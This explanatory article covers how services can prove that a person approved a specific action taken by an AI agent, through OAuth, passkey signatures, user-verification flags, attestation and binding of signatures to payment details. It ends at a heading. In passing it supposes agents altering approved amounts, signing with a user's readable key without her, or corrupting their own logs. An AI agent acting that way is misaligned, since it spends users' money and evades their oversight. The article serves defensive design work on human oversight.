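# Proving that a human approved an action taken by an AI agent

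## What has to be shown to prove that a person approved an action?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as paying, posting or sending messages. It usually works through the person's own accounts, so its requests look much like the person's own to the bank, shop or platform that receives them (the service, which technical standards call the relying party). Proof of human approval is evidence that the person approved the specific action, not merely that the agent was able to perform it. The service may want this proof before acting, and whoever judges a dispute may want it months later.

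The problem is fairly new, because login systems assume a human at the keyboard. In *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, an outline of its work, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, lists several gaps, including that services have no consistent way to verify what a user intended. It announced a working group on the subject in April 2026. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. They consider a request with a valid credential but no trail back to a person more dangerous than one with no credential, because it passes every formal check.

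### Access is not approval

For example, the owner of a small bookshop might have an agent that can use her bank account and the shop's social media account. The agent sends her two approval requests, one for a payment of 480 euros to the firm that printed her posters and one for a public post announcing a reading. Each request involves the owner, her phone, the agent and a service, which is the bank for the payment and the social platform for the post. A company, called the operator, runs the agent.

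Before either request reaches her, she has already done two things that people easily mistake for approval. She has logged in, which shows the service who is using the account, and she has given the agent access. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to give access, through a widely used standard named OAuth. The owner logs in at an authorization server, preferably with a passkey (a private key that her device or password manager keeps for one website), and agrees to the access that the agent requests. The server gives the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token, a piece of data that it presents with each later request, so she never has to give the agent her password.

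The token identifies the agent and its owner and lists permissions, mostly in broad terms. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission such as "send email" doesn't specify the task, the recipient or the content. Likewise, a token for making payments does not have to include the printer or the 480 euros.

She may also have given a standing permission, which agrees in advance to any action within stated limits, such as paying suppliers' bills of up to 500 euros. That can be sensible, and the bank could properly pay the printer on that basis. But the evidence would then show that she accepted a class of payments, not that she approved this one. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) separates the two in the data that the service receives. One flag means that the agent is acting within its mandate, which in this design is a signed statement of limits. Another means that a human approved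 this specific action, and it counts only with that human's own signature attached. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation. *Delegation Rights* (2026) makes the same distinction on other grounds, arguing that permission for one task should not become a general licence to act inside the account and that high-risk acts need separate confirmation.

A confirmation box in the agent's own app is not enough to prove approval. It may well prevent mistakes, but the bank cannot necessarily see it, as Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026) point out in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*. Kasselman and colleagues go further and state that such a confirmation is not in itself authorization; the agent has to turn it into something that the authorization server issues and the service can verify. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* says that existing standards are poorly suited to approval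 in the middle of a task, because they expect the agent's side to start the exchange. In Rosomakho and colleagues' proposal, the service starts it instead, by demanding approval for the particular payment or post and sending a signed description of it that the agent must pass on unchanged. The proposal is a first draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols, so its details may change.

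### Keys, signatures, digests and challenges

Most of the proposed proofs rely on digital signatures. The owner's phone generates two mathematically linked values, called a key pair. The private key stays secret, and the bank receives the public key when she enrols the phone. To sign a message, the phone computes a signature from the message and the private key. The bank then uses the message, the signature and the public key to check whether the signature is valid. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can make one, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

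The calculation normally runs on a digest of the message, a short value that a hash function computes from it. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest whether the input is one line or a long post with a photograph. Changing 480 to 4,800, or one comma in the post, changes the digest.

Someone who copied yesterday's signature for the printer's payment could still send it to the bank again today. To prevent this, the bank sends a challenge, a new and unpredictable value that the phone must sign, and accepts each challenge only once. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) specifies at least 128 random bits for the challenge and adds an expiry time, which is 15 minutes after issue in its example. The draft defines an approval receipt, a signed record of one approval that an outsider can check later. Schrock submitted the draft to the IETF as an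 individual, without the backing of a working group.

For the printer, then, the bank could write the payee, account and amount in a fixed format and send them to the phone with a challenge. The phone shows the payment, the owner touches the sensor, and the phone signs a digest of the details and the challenge together. The bank recomputes that digest from the payment it is about to make and accepts if

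Verify(public key, digest(payment details, challenge), signature) = yes.

That formula does not include the owner. The US standard, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), describes a signature as evidence for a third party that the claimed signatory produced it, so that the signatory cannot easily repudiate it later. Surapani and colleagues split this property, non-repudiation, into two parts: proving that the holder of a key produced a signature, which is reliably achievable, and proving that a human understood and intended the particular effect, which is an open problem.

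### Six claims

Between the formula and the statement "she approved it" lie six claims, and a full proof has to support all of them:

1. A known key signed.
2. A person acted.
3. It was the right person.
4. The signature covers this exact action.
5. The device showed the action truthfully.
6. The person considered it.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. A known key can produce a signature without any person acting. If the bookshop owner's private key is in a file that the agent's software can read, the agent can produce a valid signature for the 480 euros while she is asleep. An operator that keeps its customers' keys and signs for them once they have logged in can also sign without them acting. Schrock advises services to treat such a signature as the operator's assertion, not as the approver's signature. A key is known only because somebody recorded that the public key belongs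 to the owner. An operator that alone controls this register cannot forge her signature, but it can enter its own key under her name.

Evidence that someone approved an action doesn't show that it was the right person. If approval requires only a touch, a user's teenage son can approve a post from her phone. Devices can report whether they detected only a touch or also checked a fingerprint, face or PIN, but a PIN shows only that somebody knew it. Schrock's receipt doesn't prove who approved the action either. It ties the signature to an enrolled identifier and relies on whoever runs the register to vouch for the person behind that identifier.

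The right person may be present without having approved the action in question. Suppose she opens her banking app with a fingerprint to check her balance, and the agent then submits the printer's payment in the same session. The bank has strong evidence that she was there, but no evidence that she agreed to pay anyone. Schrock calls this the action gap and gives an example from ordinary fraud, in which a deceptive business email leads to a change of payee. Checks on the session find nothing wrong because the session is valid and the channel is approved.

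The proof also has to cover what the screen displayed, because the signed data may name the right action while the phone displays another, perhaps 48 euros instead of 480. A preview of the post might cut off after two lines when the troublesome sentence is in the fourth. Schrock calls this mismatch "the gravest risk in this protocol", since a signature does not prove what the signer was shown. Rosomakho and colleagues forbid the approval software to rely on the agent's account of the action. The software must take what it displays from the service's signed description, or from data at the service that this description identifies. That removes one source of false text, but the phone's software still has to display the text correctly.

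She may also see the truth without considering it. Her signature doesn't show whether she thought for a minute or signed while crossing the street. The available evidence is indirect. Schrock suggests that organisations monitor how long approvers take and how often they refuse, because approvals at close to the shortest possible time indicate that nobody reviewed the request. She can easily compare the payment's payee and amount with the invoice, but a post can be entirely correct and still be unwise, and she can judge that only by thinking about who will read it.

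A later claim on the list can be true even when an earlier one is false. For example, a thief who knows the PIN can carefully consider and approve exactly the payment shown on a truthful screen. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. The bank can check by calculation that a known key signed and that the signature covers this payment. Evidence that a person acted, and of which person it was, depends on the phone's sensors and on how the customer enrolled. Truthful display depends on software and a screen that the bank usually does not control, and no instrument can measure whether the person considered the payment. Better cryptography therefore helps prove only some of the claims. Surapani and colleagues reach the same view about intent. They would either bring in a human for consequential actions or find formal methods to show that the final action necessarily falls within the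 original instruction.

### Four situations that look alike

Weeks later the owner complains to the bank about the 480 euros. Quite different things may have happened.

| Situation | What happened | What the proof has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread its instructions | It asked to pay the wrong firm, or the right firm twice | Whether she approved the mistaken request itself or had only given access |
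| Someone else used the device | Another person approved on her phone | Whether it was the right person |
| The owner denies an approval she gave | She approved, and has forgotten it or regrets it | Whether the evidence persuades an outsider against her word |
| The owner lets software approve for her | She set up a program to answer the requests | Whether a person acted at all |

An agent can misread its instructions even without an attacker. A request like "settle the poster bill" gives only a goal, and the agent has to infer the firm, the invoice and the amount. If the user had seen the wrong firm's name on a screen that accurately showed the payment, and had approved it, the error would still have started with the agent, but she would have had a fair chance to stop it. If the bank holds only an access token, it cannot show that she had that chance.

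The other three are harder to tell apart because the bank may have the same evidence in each, a valid signature from the customer's enrolled key and her statement that she never agreed. The signature proves that her key was used, but not whether a thief used it or she used it and forgot. A fingerprint check makes a thief less likely, but it does little to rule out a son whose fingerprint she once enrolled on the phone.

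Software that approves actions on the owner's behalf is hard to guard against because most safeguards protect her from other people, and here she is bypassing them herself. Ganesan notes that passkeys require a human gesture at every use and that an autonomous process cannot operate them. But a service can rely on this only if it knows what holds the key. Some devices supply an attestation, a manufacturer-backed statement of the kind of hardware or software involved. Without one, a service may be unable to distinguish a phone that required a touch from a program that only reported one.

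### Why the operator's log is weak evidence

Suppose the agent's operator now produces a log entry recording that the owner pressed "Approve" at 10:42. The operator may be honest, but it controls the record and has a stake in the answer, because if the owner didn't approve the action, the mistake may be its agent's. Schrock describes the typical human approval today as a click in a workflow tool, stored in a database that the operator of the approval system can alter. Even an unaltered entry shows only that the operator's software registered a click. The bank has to trust the operator about who clicked and what the screen displayed.

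If the agent's own process writes the log, whatever misleads the agent may also corrupt what it records. Ganesan therefore has a separate component write the records and sign each one with a key that the agent never holds.

Operators can make their logs harder to alter by chaining them, so that each entry contains a digest of the one before. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain from that point on. This exposes a careless edit, but an operator that holds the only copy can rebuild the whole chain. Some logs protect their entries with a secret shared by the writer and the checker. Schrock explains that only a party with the secret can check these entries. Outsiders therefore have no reason to trust them, and anyone with the secret could also have written them. Public-key signatures let outsiders check the entries, but an operator can still sign two conflicting histories and show one to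 the bank and the other to the owner. Ganesan proposes sending every service the latest digest in the chain with each request, so that outsiders hold pieces of the history from the time it was made. None of these methods detects an entry that was false when it was written.

Several proposals therefore have the person sign. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), only the user's private key can sign the record of what the agent may do, which reduces reliance on the operator as a go-between. That record sets limits and a time window before the agent starts, so it proves a standing permission. With Schrock's receipt, the approver signs each exact action, which is closer to what the bank needs for the 480 euros.

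The operator's log can still help in a dispute. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to include at least the agent, the person it acted for, the action requested, the decision and the time. The bank could use these records to work out which agent sent the payment request and under whose authority. The required minimum does not include the owner's signature or a record of what she saw.

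## What does a passkey check prove about the person?

The bookshop owner's phone probably already holds a passkey for her bank, so asking her to use it is the simplest way for the bank to get a signature from her and not from the agent's operator. This exchange follows the rules in *Web Authentication* (2026), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that browsers, phones and password managers implement. The current version, Level 3, became official on 25 August 2026. The first two versions date from March 2019 and April 2021, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

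People mostly use passkeys to log in, but W3C treats each passkey signature as confirmation that the user agreed to one particular transaction, such as a login or a purchase. The signature is made by the authenticator, which is the hardware or software that holds the passkey. Whether the signature proves that the user agreed depends on what the authenticator signs.

### One signature, step by step

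The bank stored the passkey's public key when the owner registered it. Every later use follows the same course.

The bank's server starts by sending a challenge. The sample code in the standard uses 32 random bytes and gives the user five minutes to respond. The request can also list the passkeys the bank will accept, and it specifies whether the bank wants the authenticator to check who is using it.

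Her browser then writes a short text called the client data, which contains the challenge, the type of operation and the origin (the address of the site that made the request). The browser computes the SHA-256 digest of this text and passes the digest, rather than the text, to the authenticator, along with the bank's domain name.

The authenticator looks for a passkey that belongs to that domain and asks the owner for a gesture, such as a touch or a fingerprint. It then writes its own part, the authenticator data, appends the digest from the browser and signs the two together:

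signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data + digest(client data)).

In the ordinary case, without optional extras, the signed data are 69 bytes long:

| Part | Length | Who supplies it | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site digest | 32 bytes | Authenticator | SHA-256 digest of the bank's domain name |
| Flags | 1 byte | Authenticator | Yes-or-no statements about the person and the passkey |
| Counter | 4 bytes | Authenticator | A number that rises with each signature, or zero |
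| Client data digest | 32 bytes | Browser | SHA-256 digest of the text with the challenge and origin |

The phone sends back the signature, the authenticator data and the full client data. The bank checks that the challenge is the one it sent, that the origin is its own site and that the site digest matches its domain. It also checks the flags. Then it recomputes the digest of the client data and verifies the signature with the public key it stored at registration.

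These checks prove to the bank that the enrolled key answered a fresh request from its own site. An old signature fails because it contains an old challenge. A copy of the bank's website on another domain can't collect a usable signature, because the browser would write the wrong origin and the authenticator would find no passkey for that domain.

The counter gives the bank limited evidence about whether the private key has been copied. If the bank last saw 41 from this passkey and now receives 41 or less, two copies of the key may be in use. W3C calls this a signal and not proof, because a fault in the device or replies processed out of order can have the same effect. The bank also can't tell whether the original or the copy made the signature it received. Authenticators that keep no counter always send zero, so the bank can't use this check with them.

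The data a passkey signs has no field for a payee, an amount or the text of a post. The bank can make the signature cover a payment by putting a digest of the payment in the challenge, but a passkey check doesn't do this by itself. If the challenge is purely random, the signed data has the same form whether the owner is approving the 480-euro payment or looking at her balance.

### Reading the flags byte

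The single byte of flags holds everything that the authenticator reports about the person. MDN's *Authenticator data*, a page in a reference work for web developers, gives the position of each bit, counting from zero at the right. Suppose the bank receives 00011101:

| Bit | Value | Flag | Meaning of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | User presence | Someone interacted with the authenticator |
| 2 | 1 | User verification | A local check, such as a fingerprint or PIN, succeeded |
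| 3 | 1 | Backup eligible | The passkey may exist on more than one device |
| 4 | 1 | Backed up | A backup exists at the moment |

Bits 1 and 5 have no use yet, and bits 6 and 7 show whether more data follows. The bank could expect this byte from a phone that checked a fingerprint and syncs its passkeys through the cloud. A USB security key that required only a touch might send 00000001 instead.

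User presence is the weaker of the two checks on the person. W3C defines the test as a simple interaction, typically a touch, with a yes-or-no result. By definition, it involves no fingerprint recognition, PIN or password. Every ordinary passkey signature requires it, so a user-presence value of 1 is normal and doesn't show whether the owner, her assistant or her son touched the key.

User verification is meant to establish that the correct person was present, not just some person, according to web.dev, Google's site for web developers. The check happens entirely on the device. The phone compares the fingerprint or PIN with the stored one and uses the private key to sign only if they match. The bank receives one bit indicating that the check succeeded, never the fingerprint itself, and the bit is the same for a fingerprint as for a four-digit PIN.

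According to the W3C standard, two or more signatures from the same passkey that carry this bit indicate that the same user made them all. The bit does not concretely identify that user to the service. The standard also assumes that each authenticator has one user, and people who share access to it count as the same user. A son whose fingerprint is enrolled on his mother's phone therefore counts as the same user as her.

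The bank also must not count the bit as proof of identity the first time it is 1 if it was 0 at registration and in every earlier check. W3C recommends that the bank ask for another proof of equal strength before it starts relying on the bit. Otherwise, whoever first sets up a PIN on an unprotected security key would become its verified user.

### Required, preferred or discouraged

The service decides how much it wants to know. It can set user verification to one of three values in its request:

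- *Required* means that the operation fails unless the authenticator performs the check.
- *Preferred*, the default, means that the authenticator should perform the check if it can, but the operation goes ahead without it.
- *Discouraged* means that the service doesn't want the check, for example because it would slow the user down. Some devices perform it anyway.

web.dev illustrates the difference with a Mac on which the fingerprint sensor is unavailable, perhaps because the laptop is closed and connected to a screen. Under "preferred", the Mac offers a button to skip the check, and the bit is 0. Under "required", it asks for the system password. Some users give up at that point, which is why web.dev recommends "preferred" for services that care more about convenience than protection.

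Accepting a passkey check without user verification is a reasonable trade-off for logging in, but not for approving a payment, because the check gives the bank no evidence about which person acted. The W3C standard lets a service require verification for some operations and not others, so the bank could ask for a touch to show the balance and a fingerprint to pay the printer.

Besides setting the value to "required", the bank has to check that the bit in the reply is 1 and reject the reply if it is not. The authenticator doesn't sign the setting, so the signature alone doesn't show what the bank asked for. The bank also has to keep the reply, because a database record of "passkey check succeeded" would not show later whether the phone had checked a fingerprint or only registered a touch.

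### Password managers that report a check they did not make

web.dev tells services that they can consider the flags genuine as long as the signature is valid. This is correct in one sense, since a valid signature shows that nobody changed the flags after the authenticator signed them. It does not show that they were true when the authenticator wrote them.

Several password managers report that they verified the user when they did not. *Known Issues*, a list on the developer reference site passkeys.dev, names products that do not implement user verification as the standard demands. As of 9 April 2026 it has nine entries from six providers, with browser extensions and apps listed separately. Seven of the nine set the verification bit to 1 without verifying the user, even when the service requires it. These are all five browser extensions on the list, from 1Password, Bitwarden, KeePassXC, Okta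 Personal and Proton Pass, and the Proton Pass and Strongbox apps. The 1Password and Okta Personal apps perform the check and report it accurately.

The list covers only providers with a known problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is among all passkeys. Some entries may also not apply to the version on a given user's computer today. But the two apps that behave correctly show that a password manager can meet the requirement, and the other seven entries show that a service cannot assume a 1 means the check took place. Skipping the check and reporting 1 is worse than skipping it and reporting 0, because with a 0 the bank would know there had been no check and could refuse the payment.

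The usual defence is that the user has already proved who she is by unlocking the password manager. In *Standards Compliant Passkey User Verification*, a discussion on Bitwarden's user forum, one participant asks whether he would have to enter his PIN or fingerprint again at each site after just using it to open the vault. Other users answer that a site that requires verification should get it, but that an open vault should be enough for a site that discourages it. The issue mattered to the user who started the discussion because his employer's login system accepted passkeys from Apple and YubiKeys by default, but he had to add Bitwarden to the permitted list by hand. He also wrote that Bitwarden had announced support for proper verification and then removed the commitment from its help pages.

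The defence has some force for logins, because someone has already shown that they can open the vault, and a second check a minute later adds little except annoyance. But W3C defines user verification as the step that authorises one particular use of the key, and if the service requires verification, the gesture for that use has to include it. This matters much more for an approval than for a login. Suppose the owner unlocks her password manager at nine, and at eleven the bank asks her to approve the printer's payment. A verification bit of 1 should mean that she, or someone with her PIN, passed a check at eleven. With one of these extensions, it means only that someone unlocked the vault at some earlier time. Since then, she may have left the desk, and her agent may have been working in the same browser. The bank then has evidence only about a session, which is too little to prove that she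 approved the payment, as Schrock's action gap has already shown.

### Attestation and synced passkeys

The bank could avoid the problem by using attestation to learn what kind of authenticator it is dealing with. This normally happens once, at registration, when the authenticator signs the new public key with a second private key that the manufacturer installed and sends the signature with a certificate from the manufacturer. The bank checks whether the certificate leads back to a manufacturer it trusts, and it can look up the model in a FIDO Alliance database. If the model performs its PIN check in protected hardware, the bank has more reason to believe a verification bit of 1. W3C directs services to the attestation to assess whether the bit is authentic.

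Many passkeys come without attestation that identifies the authenticator's maker. Some authenticators sign the new public key with the passkey's own private key, which shows that they hold that key but not who made them. Others send no attestation. In both cases, W3C states, the authenticator provides no guarantees about how it operates. It may still send a number that identifies its make and model, but the bank cannot prove that the number is authentic. This matters because the standard allows authenticators that consist only of software, and ones that keep their keys on a server. It also defines virtual authenticators for testing websites, in which the tester decides beforehand whether the presence and verification checks will succeed. Their flags have the same format as those of a phone with a fingerprint sensor.

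*Handling UP=false/UV=false from Apple's Automatic Passkey Upgrade during credential creation* (Nico, April 2025) describes passkeys that arrived with both the presence bit and the verification bit at 0. Apple devices had created them automatically after a login with a saved password. Tim Cappalli, one of the editors of the standard, replied that this was intended. The standard allows a service to accept such passkeys if the browser already has the user's consent, and the service must then expect a 0 for presence. He advised against the feature where a service needs medium or high assurance. His advice seems right for approvals. The bank may later receive valid signatures from such a passkey, with a fingerprint check each time, but the passkey's link to the bookshop owner still depends on a password login, and the bank has no record that she touched anything when the passkey was created.

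Another participant, Kosuke Koiwai, replied to Nico with a more general warning that most authenticators built into phones and computers supply no attestation, so the registration response is unsigned and a browser or extension could alter its flags. Later signatures do cover the flags, so a bank should give more weight to the verification bit in an approval than to the one from registration.

Synced passkeys make attestation harder still. A synced passkey can be copied between devices, usually through the cloud, so its owner can use it on both her phone and her laptop and still has it if she loses one of them. The standard distinguishes the authenticator that generated the passkey from the one that currently manages it, and attestation at registration concerns the one that generated it. If the phone's manufacturer vouched for the phone in March, the bank would learn nothing from that about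 the laptop that received a copy in June, or about the password manager the owner imported it into in September.

The bank can at least use the two backup bits as a warning that a passkey may exist on more than one device. The authenticator sets the "backup eligible" bit when it creates the passkey, and the value must never change. A 0 means the passkey should stay on one device. The "backed up" bit may change over time. However, Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, notes in its developer documentation that the eligibility bit is only a hint unless a trusted attestation supports it.

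Specialists disagree, sometimes bitterly, about whether synced passkeys were a mistake. Arshad Noor of the security company StrongKey complained in the same discussion that synced passkeys put private keys in the cloud and abandoned the protection that the first version of the standard offered. He thinks people should own two hardware keys, so that losing one does not lock them out, and he would permit high-risk transactions only with a passkey in a dedicated security chip. Cappalli called the message a rant and asked him to stop, without addressing its technical points.

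Noor's distinction between levels of risk is useful for approvals. A bank could accept a synced passkey for a 480-euro poster bill but, for a house purchase, require an attested key that cannot leave its device. But most people own no hardware key, let alone two, and for them the realistic alternative to a synced passkey is often a password. The stronger key also protects only against copying and false reports, and does not stop a son who knows the PIN from using it.

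### Cloudflare's test for being human

In 2021 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks and automated traffic, tried using security keys to prove that visitors were human. The keys were meant to replace CAPTCHAs, the puzzles in which visitors pick out pictures of buses or traffic lights. In *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs*, Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare estimated that each puzzle took 32 seconds and that humanity spent about 500 years a day on them. In the replacement he described, a visitor clicked a button, plugged in a security key and touched it. Cloudflare then checked the attestation to see whether the key came from a trusted manufacturer.

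Cloudflare designed the scheme not to identify the visitor. It used only the registration step of the passkey standard, with no username, and discarded the new public key afterwards. To prevent tracking, manufacturers give the same attestation key to a batch of at least 100,000 devices. Cloudflare's *Introducing Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Private Web Attestation with Cross/Multi-Vendor Hardware* (2021) reports that by August 2021 the company had extended the scheme to fingerprint and face sensors built into people's own devices.

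*Let The Right One In* (Whalen, Meunier and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at Cloudflare, analysed 1,896 sessions from a public demonstration of attestation. Users needed 10.6 seconds on average, about half the time for a picture puzzle, and 75% of the 93 who answered a survey said that they were likely to use it. However, only about half of the attempts succeeded, and browsers and devices behaved inconsistently. If a service insists on attestation, some willing and honest users will be unable to provide it.

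The main objection was that a touch does not show that a human was present. The blog post *Cloudflare says its time to end captcha* (2021) reports that Ackermann Yuriy, head of the consulting firm Webauthn Works, pointed out that attestation proves only the device model. Meunier had conceded in the original announcement that a drinking bird, the toy that dips its beak into a glass, could pass the test if it pressed the sensor. Whalen and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in touch sensors but considered fingerprint and face sensors resilient to it.

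Cloudflare's defence was that a machine pressing a key could answer only as fast as the key produced attestations, which was slower than the commercial services that already solved CAPTCHAs for a fee. This was a sensible answer for a company trying to hold back millions of automated visits, but it doesn't help the bank, because one false touch is enough to pay a bill. Unlike Cloudflare, the bank knows which key it enrolled, so a stranger can't get through with other security keys. The remaining danger is that the owner arranges for her own key to answer without her. The manufacturer's certificate offers little protection against this, because the key is genuine.

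Cloudflare later adopted a different system, Turnstile, for ordinary visitors. Wolters, Guerreiro and Martinetti announced in *Cloudflare is free of CAPTCHAs; Turnstile is free for everyone* that it had replaced every CAPTCHA the company issued. The older scheme remains in Cloudflare's documentation, though. *Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood*, last updated in August 2026, describes the device's message as only a statement that "someone" correctly entered a fingerprint on a trustworthy device.

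### Which of the six claims a passkey supports

The bank can say little more about the person than "someone." A full proof of approval has to support six claims, and a passkey check alone firmly establishes one of them and gives evidence for two more.

| Claim | What a passkey check contributes | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| A known key signed | Proof | The bank's own calculation and its enrolment record |
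| A person acted | Evidence, from the presence bit | The authenticator's, and the manufacturer's if there is attestation |
| It was the right person | Evidence, if the verification bit is 1 | The same, and the owner's as to who knows her PIN or has a fingerprint on her phone |
| The signature covers this exact action | Nothing, unless the bank puts a digest of the action in the challenge | The bank's own calculation, if it does |
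| The device showed the action truthfully | Nothing | Nobody's |
| The person considered it | Nothing | Nobody's |

How strongly a passkey check shows that the owner was present depends on the authenticator and on what the service requires. A hardware key with attestation, a PIN that only the owner knows and a service that requires user verification together provide good evidence that the owner was there. A browser extension that always reports success provides almost no evidence, although the service receives a valid signature and the same user-presence and user-verification flags in both cases.

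W3C defines consent as the user agreeing with what she is being asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. The authenticator can record only the gesture that is supposed to express this consent. For the printer's payment, the bank could accurately record that, after it sent the challenge and before the reply arrived, an authenticator with the owner's enrolled passkey reported a successful PIN or fingerprint check for a request from the bank's website.

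## How is an approval tied to one exact action?

To connect the fingerprint check with the 480 euros, the bank has to include the payment details in the data that the phone signs. Tying a signature to the exact details of one action is called binding.

With an ordinary passkey, the bank can send a digest of the payment in place of the random challenge, as Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* describes. The bank has to change its software, but the owner's phone and browser work as before. The bank also mixes in a number that it never uses again, because a digest of the payment alone would lose the random challenge's protection against reuse.

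### Six steps for the printer's payment

1. The bank writes the payment in one fixed form, with the fields in a set order and only one permitted way to write each value. A person reads "480", "480.00" and "EUR 480" as the same amount, but each has a different digest.
2. The bank computes the digest of that text.
3. It adds a random one-time number and an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes ahead, and computes a second digest over all three. The result is the challenge.
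4. The phone displays the payment, the owner uses her fingerprint, and the phone signs. The signature covers the client data, which contain the challenge.
5. Before paying, the bank recomputes both digests from the order it is about to carry out. It compares the result with the challenge in the signed client data, verifies the signature and the flags, and checks that the approval has not expired.
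6. The bank marks the one-time number as used and makes the payment in a single operation.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to two formulas:

payment digest = digest(payment in fixed form)

challenge = digest(payment digest, one-time number, expiry time)

In step 5, the bank must start from the order in its own payment system. If it used a description the agent sent with the signature, the agent could attach the approved description to a different order, and every check would succeed. The bank also has to keep the payment text, the one-time number, the expiry time, the client data and the authenticator data with the signature. Nobody can recover the payment details from a digest, so without the original text the signature would later show only that she approved something.

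### What the bank notices and what it misses

Suppose the owner has approved 480 euros to the printer. What the bank does next depends on what the agent sends it:

| What reaches the bank | What the bank finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same payment, for the first time | The digests match and the number is unused | It pays |
| The same payment, but for 4,800 euros | The digests differ | It refuses |
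| A different account number, which the digest covers | The digests differ | It refuses |
| A different account number, which the digest does not cover | The digests match | It pays the wrong account |
| The same signature a second time | The digests match, but the number is used | It refuses |
| The same payment after the expiry time | The approval is too old | It refuses |

The agent might change 480 to 4,800 because of a bug, or because an intruder controls it. The digests don't show which field changed, but the bank can refuse the payment without knowing that. The agent can't fix the mismatch without a new signature from her phone. But binding doesn't help if the agent misread the invoice and asked for 4,800 from the beginning. She would have signed for that amount and the bank would pay it. Only she could have caught the mistake, by checking the amount on her screen before signing.

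A field missing from the fixed form is more dangerous than a changed one because no check fails. If the form contains the amount, the currency and the payee's name but not the account number, the agent can keep the printer's name and send the money to any account. The signature would still be valid, and the bank might not learn of the problem until the printer asked for his money. The safest rule is to compute the digest over every field that the payment system will act on, not just the ones the designer thought were important.

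If the same signature arrives twice, the digests match both times, and only the bank's record of used numbers stops the owner from paying 960 euros. The second copy may come from a thief, or from an agent that tried again because a broken connection kept it from getting a reply. The bank has to look up the number and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies arrive together, the bank may find the number unused both times and accept both. The expiry time keeps this record short, because the bank can delete a number once the approval is too old to be accepted.

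### Which details the signature has to cover

The same procedure works for a post or a message, but the fields are different:

| Action | Details to cover | Easy to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Account to pay from, payee's name and account number, amount, currency, date, reference | Whether the payment repeats |
| Post | Account that publishes it, full text, every attachment, audience, time of publication | Whether it replaces or answers an existing post |
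| Message | Account that sends it, every recipient, subject, full text, every attachment | Blind copies and the members of a group address |

Each approval also has to include the name of the service and the kind of action. Otherwise, the agent could present the owner's approval of a draft as approval to publish it.

For attachments, the service can include a digest of each file, so that nobody can replace the photograph after she has approved the post. A link is harder to cover because the signature fixes only the address, and whoever runs the page can change its content at any time.

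Group addresses cause a similar problem. An address for the bookshop's customers might reach 40 people when she approves the message and 400 when the agent sends it. The signed text therefore has to list the members, not just the group.

Text also needs a fixed form because computers can store "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look identical on screen but have different digests, so a platform that converts one into the other would refuse a post that the owner had approved.

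### Approving a session or a type of tool

An agent could avoid most of this work by asking for one approval for a whole session or a type of tool, such as "make payments", but that approval would cover many more actions. An approval of the exact details covers only one payment, which the bank can make only once. An approval of the payment tool covers every payment the account can fund, whoever the payee is. An approval of the session may also cover changes to her address or her spending limits.

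If the amount changes from 480 to 4,800 euros under one of these broad approvals, the bank can't use her approval to detect the change, because it covers both amounts.

### The EU rule on dynamic linking

European law already requires binding for many online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the technical rules for strong customer authentication, in which the bank checks at least two of three things: something the payer knows, something she has (such as her enrolled phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). The check must produce an authentication code that the bank may accept only once.

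Article 5 of the regulation, headed "Dynamic linking", adds four requirements:

- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to the amount and payee that she agreed to.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The bank would therefore have to reject the code if the amount changed to 4,800 euros. But the rule leaves out some fields that a careful bank would sign. The agent could change the payment date or the invoice number in the reference line without invalidating the code.

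The word "payee" can also be interpreted in different ways. In *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, a questioner asks the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, whether the code could cover only a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. This would be a milder form of the missing-field problem, because the code could match more than one account. If it covered only the last four digits of the account number, for example, about one account in 10,000 would match.

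There is another gap for batches, where the code has to be specific to the total and to the payees. Suppose the owner approves 480 euros for the printer and 120 euros for a paper supplier, and the agent swaps the two amounts. The total and the payees are unchanged, so a code that covers only what the rule lists would stay valid. A digest of the complete batch would expose the swap. The digest is the same length even for a file with thousands of account numbers, like those mentioned in a question the EBA answered, though the owner would not read that many lines before approving them.

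The code doesn't have to be a digital signature. The EBA's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* concerns banks that text the payment details and a code to the payer, who should check the details before using the code. If the bank generates the code, it knows the code before the payer does, so to an outsider the code is weaker evidence than a signature that only the payer's phone could have made.

The regulation also lets the bank skip strong authentication if the printer is on a list of trusted payees that the owner set up earlier, or if she authenticated the first in a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. The bank may also skip it for online payments of up to 30 euros, as long as the earlier ones since she last authenticated total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. Payments that the bank's monitoring rates as low risk can also be exempt, within limits on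 the amount and the bank's fraud rate.

These exemptions suit agents, which may make many small or repeated purchases. But when an exemption applies, the bank has at most a standing permission and no approval of the particular payment. The regulation also applies only to payment providers, so the social platform has no such duty when the agent publishes a post.

### Sending the details to the owner's phone

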